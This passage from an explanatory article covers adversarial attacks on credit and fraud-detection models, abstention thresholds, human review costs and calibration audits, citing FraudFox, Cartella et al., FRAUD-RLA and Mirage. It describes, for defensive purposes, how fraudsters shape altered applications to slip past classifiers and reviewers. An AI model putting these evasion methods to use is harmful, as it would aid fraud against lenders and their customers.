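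This test could be more conclusive on loan data than in any of the image experiments. Nobody can search every possible image, so a better attack may always turn up. But the earlier applicant, who can edit ten fields with five possible values each, has only 8,440 ways to change up to three of them, and about 9.8 million ways to fill in all ten. A lender could score all 8,440 altered records for each of thousands of past defaulters. If none of a defaulter's records gets through, no attack within those limits can succeed for that defaulter. Fields with many possible values are also manageable, because a tree ensemble gives the same output for every value between two neighbouring split points.

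The result would depend on the list of editable fields, so the lender should repeat the test with a longer list that includes fields applicants could change with forged documents or a dishonest broker's help. It should also compare the rejection rule with a model that ignores the editable fields. Applicants cannot fool that model by falsifying those fields, so the rule is worthwhile only if referrals and the remaining successful attacks cost the lender less than the model's weaker predictions would.

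## Human review and evidence from working systems

When a model abstains, the institution can assign the case to a reviewer, leave it waiting, or decline it. Each option costs money or damages goodwill, so the value of an alarm depends on how many cases it flags and how many the staff can handle.

### A day of alarms

Suppose a payment company handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are adversarial. Its abstention score catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. The company gets 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real attacks.

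With the costs from the earlier payment example (5 for a review and 500 for a missed fraud), reviews cover their cost only if at least 1% of the reviewed payments are fraudulent. Reviewing every alarm here would cost about 50,000 and save 45,000. The balance would improve if some of the false alarms were ordinary, undisguised frauds.

If the company's team can review only 2,000 payments a day, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.19%. The stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If the scores of clean and adversarial payments follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detection rate falls from 90% to 76%. Although this score has an AUROC of 0.995, fewer than 4% of its alarms at the stricter threshold are real attacks.

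The table compares what the company could do, assuming that blocking a good customer costs 20 and that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Response to alarms | Attacks stopped | Good customers blocked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,089 | 90 | 0 | −5,400 |
| Decline all 10,089 | 90 | 9,999 | −155,000 |
| Review 2,000 at random, approve the rest | 18 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Review the 2,000 with the highest scores | 76 | 0 | 28,000 |

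The staff and the score are the same in the last two rows. The company gains only if reviewers start with the most suspicious cases. Holding the other 8,089 payments until a reviewer is free would not help, because the backlog would pass 56,000 within a week.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they missed a fifth of the attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of good customers, the team in the last row would stop 61 attacks and block 19 good customers, and the net gain would fall to about 20,000.

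### Choosing cases for investigators

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses in production to screen orders for fraud. The system combines the scores of several fraud models and adjusts their weights as it receives data on which orders were fraudulent. It then passes each order or sends it to investigators, depending on the order's fraud probability and value.

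Investigating every order with a high expected loss would delay almost all expensive purchases, including honest ones. Butler and colleagues therefore also count the profit margin m, the share d of the order's value lost to a fraud, the cost c of an investigation, and the cost f of annoying an honest customer. For an order of value v, the system should investigate when the fraud probability exceeds

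(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

This formula assumes that sending an honest order to an investigator loses the sale. If the sale went ahead after the check, the cutoff would be (c + f)/(vd + f). The table compares the two cutoffs for a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of 5 and an annoyance cost of 20.

| Order value | Cutoff if investigation loses the sale | Cutoff if honest sales go ahead |
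|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 38% |
| 500 | 14% | 5.3% |
| 5,000 | 10.5% | 0.6% |

The assumption makes little difference for cheap orders, but for an order of 5,000 it determines whether a payment with a 5% chance of fraud gets any review. A company that reviews orders quickly enough to keep its honest customers can let its classifier abstain far more often on expensive orders.

Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system and then place orders that score just below the cutoff, where they pass without investigation. The system therefore learns most from orders close to the cutoff. It weights each new order by βe^(−αD), where D is the order's distance from the cutoff and α and β are adjustable settings. A separate adjustment reduces the influence of older patterns.

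A bank could look for the same clustering as a sign of adaptive attackers. If a growing share of confirmed frauds scored just below the review threshold, someone might have worked out where it was. The bank would have to compare that share with an earlier period, since frauds tend to score higher than honest payments even when attackers don't know the threshold.

The number of investigators also changes from month to month. FraudFox prepares a range of settings in advance and discards any that another beats on both the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation. Managers can then choose one that suits their current staff. Butler and colleagues report that losses fell visibly after Amazon introduced the system, but they don't give amounts or measure how many deliberately altered orders it catches.

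### Referrals when nobody attacks

Even without attackers, a lender may get more referrals than it planned for. In *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) tested a form of ambiguity rejection on six credit data sets. Their method splits the training data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. It uses these confidence scores to choose a threshold for the target coverage, then trains the final model on all the data.

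The table shows their results with boosted trees at two coverage targets. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the extra cases referred at the lower target that the model would have got wrong.

| Data set | Coverage, 99% target | Error rate | Coverage, 75% target | Error rate | Additional referrals that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 99.4% | 10.1% | 84.9% | 3.7% | 48% |
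| CSDS3 | 99.1% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 11.7% | 42% |
| UCI Credit | 99.3% | 18.6% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 37% |
| CSDS1 | 98.0% | 13.7% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 23% |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 99.0% | 5.8% | 74.8% | 1.9% | 18% |
| CSDS2 | 98.3% | 1.8% | 62.0% | 1.3% | 3% |

Abstention lowered the error rate on every data set, but the number of additional cases reviewers would have to check to find one that the model would have got wrong varied widely. It was about two on Lending Club loans and about 38 on CSDS2, where only about 2% of borrowers default. Fraud is often rarer still, so a bank that refers payments based only on the model's low confidence could waste most of its reviewers' time.

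Coverage also missed its target by up to 13 percentage points. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that rare defaults make the threshold hard to estimate on CSDS1 and CSDS2. Changes over time probably matter as well. Coverage missed the 75% target by more than a point on all four data sets they tested on later loans, but was within 0.2 points of it on the two they split at random.

When abstention is used as an alarm, these misses change the false alarm rate. On CSDS1, a threshold meant to withhold 1% of decisions withheld 2% on later loans, with no attack simulated. The same change at the payment company would add about 10,000 false alarms a day. A lender therefore needs to check whether its ordinary applicants have changed before it can treat a rise in referrals as evidence of an attack.

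### Confident decisions that depend on a few fields

Some decisions deserve review even when the model is confident. For example, a model may give an applicant a 95% probability of repayment based almost entirely on one field. If that field is missing, out of date or false, the decision may be wrong. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) tried to find such cases in seven tabular data sets, three of them about credit.

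They call a case brittle if the model is at least 90% confident and random damage to the fields either flips the prediction or removes at least half of its margin. With two classes, the margin is the distance from even odds, measured in log-odds. The damage consists of masking groups of fields, dropping some of their values or adding noise.

Their fragility score comes from a separate test. It replaces groups of fields with neutral values, such as the average in the training data, starting with the group that matters most to the prediction. It also weakens the fields gradually. The score then averages three quantities:

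- the average share of the margin lost as the groups disappear
- 1 divided by the number of groups removed before the prediction flips
- 1 divided by the mildest gradual damage that flips it, on a scale from 0 to 1, or zero if nothing does.

Suppose one applicant's decision loses 60% of its margin on average, flips after two removals, and flips when the gradual damage reaches 0.5. The three quantities are 0.6, 0.5 and 2, which average 1.03. The formula 1 − e^(−u), where u is the average, converts this to a score of 0.64. For another applicant, the margin falls by 10% on average and the decision survives ten removals and all the gradual damage. This applicant's score is 0.06, even if the model was equally confident about both.

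Cenacchi and colleagues simulated a team that could review 20% of the confident predictions. Choosing cases by fragility score found 88.9% of the brittle ones, compared with 31.8% to 37.4% for confidence or energy scores and an expected 20% or so for random choice. The test put the confidence scores at a disadvantage because the model was at least 90% confident in every case, which left little variation to rank.

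The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A table in the paper gives 91.4% instead of 88.9%. With two classes, the paper's formula for the energy score ranks cases in the same order as confidence, so the two should have equal AUROCs, but their reported AUROCs differ on all six two-class data sets.

Another test removed values only from fields that were sometimes missing in real records. The fragility score had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative outside the method and 0.48 for confidence. This test is closer to what a lender would see, although the missing values were still simulated.

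None of these tests included an attacker. Someone who falsifies an income replaces it with a favourable value, whereas the tests replace values with neutral ones or damage them at random. The fragility score might still detect some false applications, because replacing a false income with the average could reverse an approval that depended on it. To test this, a lender could remove only the fields that applicants can falsify, then compare falsified applications with honest ones. As with the neighbourhood search, honest applicants whose approval depends on their income would cause false alarms.

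### Attacks designed with reviewers in mind

Fraudsters can also prepare for human review. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony adapted three standard attacks to mostly avoid the fields a reviewer is likely to check (*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, 2021). They used the German Credit data with a boosted-tree model, and assumed that reviewers look at 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's amount and purpose.

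The attacks try to keep the altered application close to the original, but the new distance measure gives each field a different weight. The weight is

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv],

where h is 1 for a field that reviewers check and 0 otherwise, and v is the field's importance to the model. With α and β both set to 0.5, the weights are as follows.

| Field | Importance to the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
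| Checked | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Unchecked | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Unchecked | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Changing an important field that reviewers check adds 19 times as much distance as making the same change to an equally important field they ignore. The attack therefore tends to change fields that affect the score but that reviewers ignore.

The lender's cutoff mattered even more. The model rejected applications with a risk above 0.192, but the original attack software used a cutoff of 0.5, so it stopped too early and none of its attacks succeeded. Once Cartella and colleagues changed this to the real cutoff, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had correctly rejected. A lender that tested its model with the unmodified software would have concluded that the model was safe.

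The next table shows how many checked fields the attacks changed per application, calculated from the paper's totals. In the last column, the attacks were also barred from changing age, credit history and two other fields that the applicant could not edit.

| Attack | Ordinary distance | New weights | New weights, editable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
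| ZOO | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The new weights greatly reduced the boundary attack's changes to checked fields but had little effect on ZOO, which already changed few of these fields. In one case, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, and the risk fell from 0.275 to 0.127. No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it does not show how many of the altered applications would have fooled one.

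Reviewers can make such attacks harder by checking a few randomly chosen fields that they normally ignore. If a fraudster has changed 3 of 10 such fields, a reviewer who checks 2 at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one false value. This helps only with applications that reach a reviewer.

Cartella and colleagues also tested a fraud detection system that was in use at the time. They trained a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without the usual human check. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

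This is rare evidence from a working system, but the researchers withheld most details for security reasons. They do not describe what happened to the other 38 transactions, so the test does not measure how well the human check worked. They assumed the attacker had the training data, which would make an attack easier than it is for most fraudsters. But they expect more attacks would succeed if the altered transactions had to reach a lower risk score on the substitute model before submission.

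### What a card thief knows

Card thieves usually know much less than the attackers in these experiments. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that the training data for fraud models are generally not available online. Thieves can learn about the model by making payments with stolen cards, but the bank may block some of the cards.

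Blocking cards makes queries expensive for a thief. Suppose half of the thief's test payments lead to a blocked card. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would use up about 500 cards, which would cost $10,000 at the $20 per card that Kireev and colleagues estimate. A rejection rule can raise this cost by catching test payments, even if it fails to stop the final fraud. But it has to work quickly, because if a reviewer takes a day to block a card, the thief can use it for many more tests.

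Thieves also can't see most of the past activity that fraud models rely on. In a doctoral thesis based partly on real industrial data, Lunghi (2025) found that thieves know little about the cards they steal. For example, a thief may know a card's number and expiry date but not that its owner spends 20 to 60 at a time, mostly at two shops. A payment of 45 at a third shop would look ordinary among all payments but unusual for that card.

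Novelty rejection might therefore work better on card payments than the image experiments suggest, if it compares each payment with the cardholder's own history. A thief who has taken over the customer's online account and read the statements could imitate that history. Honest customers also change their habits, for example when they travel, so the comparison will produce false alarms.

Lunghi also tested common attacks from the research literature on fraud detection and found that they performed poorly, because their designers had assumed a different kind of attacker. Surviving them is therefore weak evidence that a bank's system is secure. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for card fraud. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find the payments that bring in the most money over time with limited knowledge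 of the system. This attack would be a more relevant test of a rejection rule than one that needs the model's gradients, especially if each blocked card counted as a loss.

### Lenders that abstain on purpose

Rabanser and colleagues built Mirage, a working version of the method the dishonest lender uses in their example above. The retrained model still predicts the right outcome for the targeted group.

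Training works as usual for applicants outside the group, but for those inside it, training pushes the model towards a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C for the right class, where C is the number of classes and ε sets how much confidence remains. With two classes and an ε of 0.2, the target is 0.6. If the lender abstains whenever confidence is below 0.7, an applicant to whom the model would have given a 95% probability of repaying now goes to a slow manual review. An audit that only counts wrong predictions would not detect this change.

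In one experiment on credit data, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They made up 2.16% of the data.

| Measure | Before Mirage | After Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all applicants | 91.71% | 91.78% |
| Accuracy, targeted group | 93.61% | 93.73% |
| Average calibration error | 0.0094 | 0.0292 |

Rabanser and colleagues expose the manipulation with Confidential Guardian, a method that measures calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An auditor supplies reference records with known outcomes and sorts the model's predictions into bins by confidence. In a well-calibrated model, about 60% of the predictions made with 60% confidence are right. If a third of the predictions in that bin come from a targeted group for which the model is right 94% of the time, accuracy in the bin rises to about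 71%. In the credit experiment, the gap in the targeted bin was 11.35 percentage points.

A dishonest lender could show the auditor a different model or invent the confidence scores. Confidential Guardian prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to a particular model, then proves that this model produced the predictions and that no bin has a gap above an agreed tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

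For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per record on a laptop and required sending 2.79 megabytes of data. Checking 10,000 records would take about 70 minutes and 28 gigabytes, which is practical for an occasional audit. But the credit model was a small neural network. For the larger of the two image models, each record took about 333 seconds.

The audit works only if the reference records include enough people from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people from the data. In the credit experiment, a random sample of 1,000 applications would contain only about 22 from the targeted group. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore collect extra records from the groups most at risk.

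Setting the tolerance is also difficult. A tolerance above 0.1135 would have let the manipulated credit model pass, but a very strict one would fail honest lenders whose models are poorly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. A lender can also choose a larger ε, which makes the manipulation harder to detect but also makes the targeted applicants harder to separate from those the model is legitimately confident about.

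The audit does not cover what happens after a referral. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still make reviews slower or more demanding for some groups, so a regulator would also need each group's referral rates, waiting times and final decisions. Nor can an auditor check novelty rejection against accuracy, because a score for how unusual an application looks is not a probability that the model is right. A lender could keep its probabilities calibrated, pass the audit, and still use the novelty score to refer applicants it wants to avoid.
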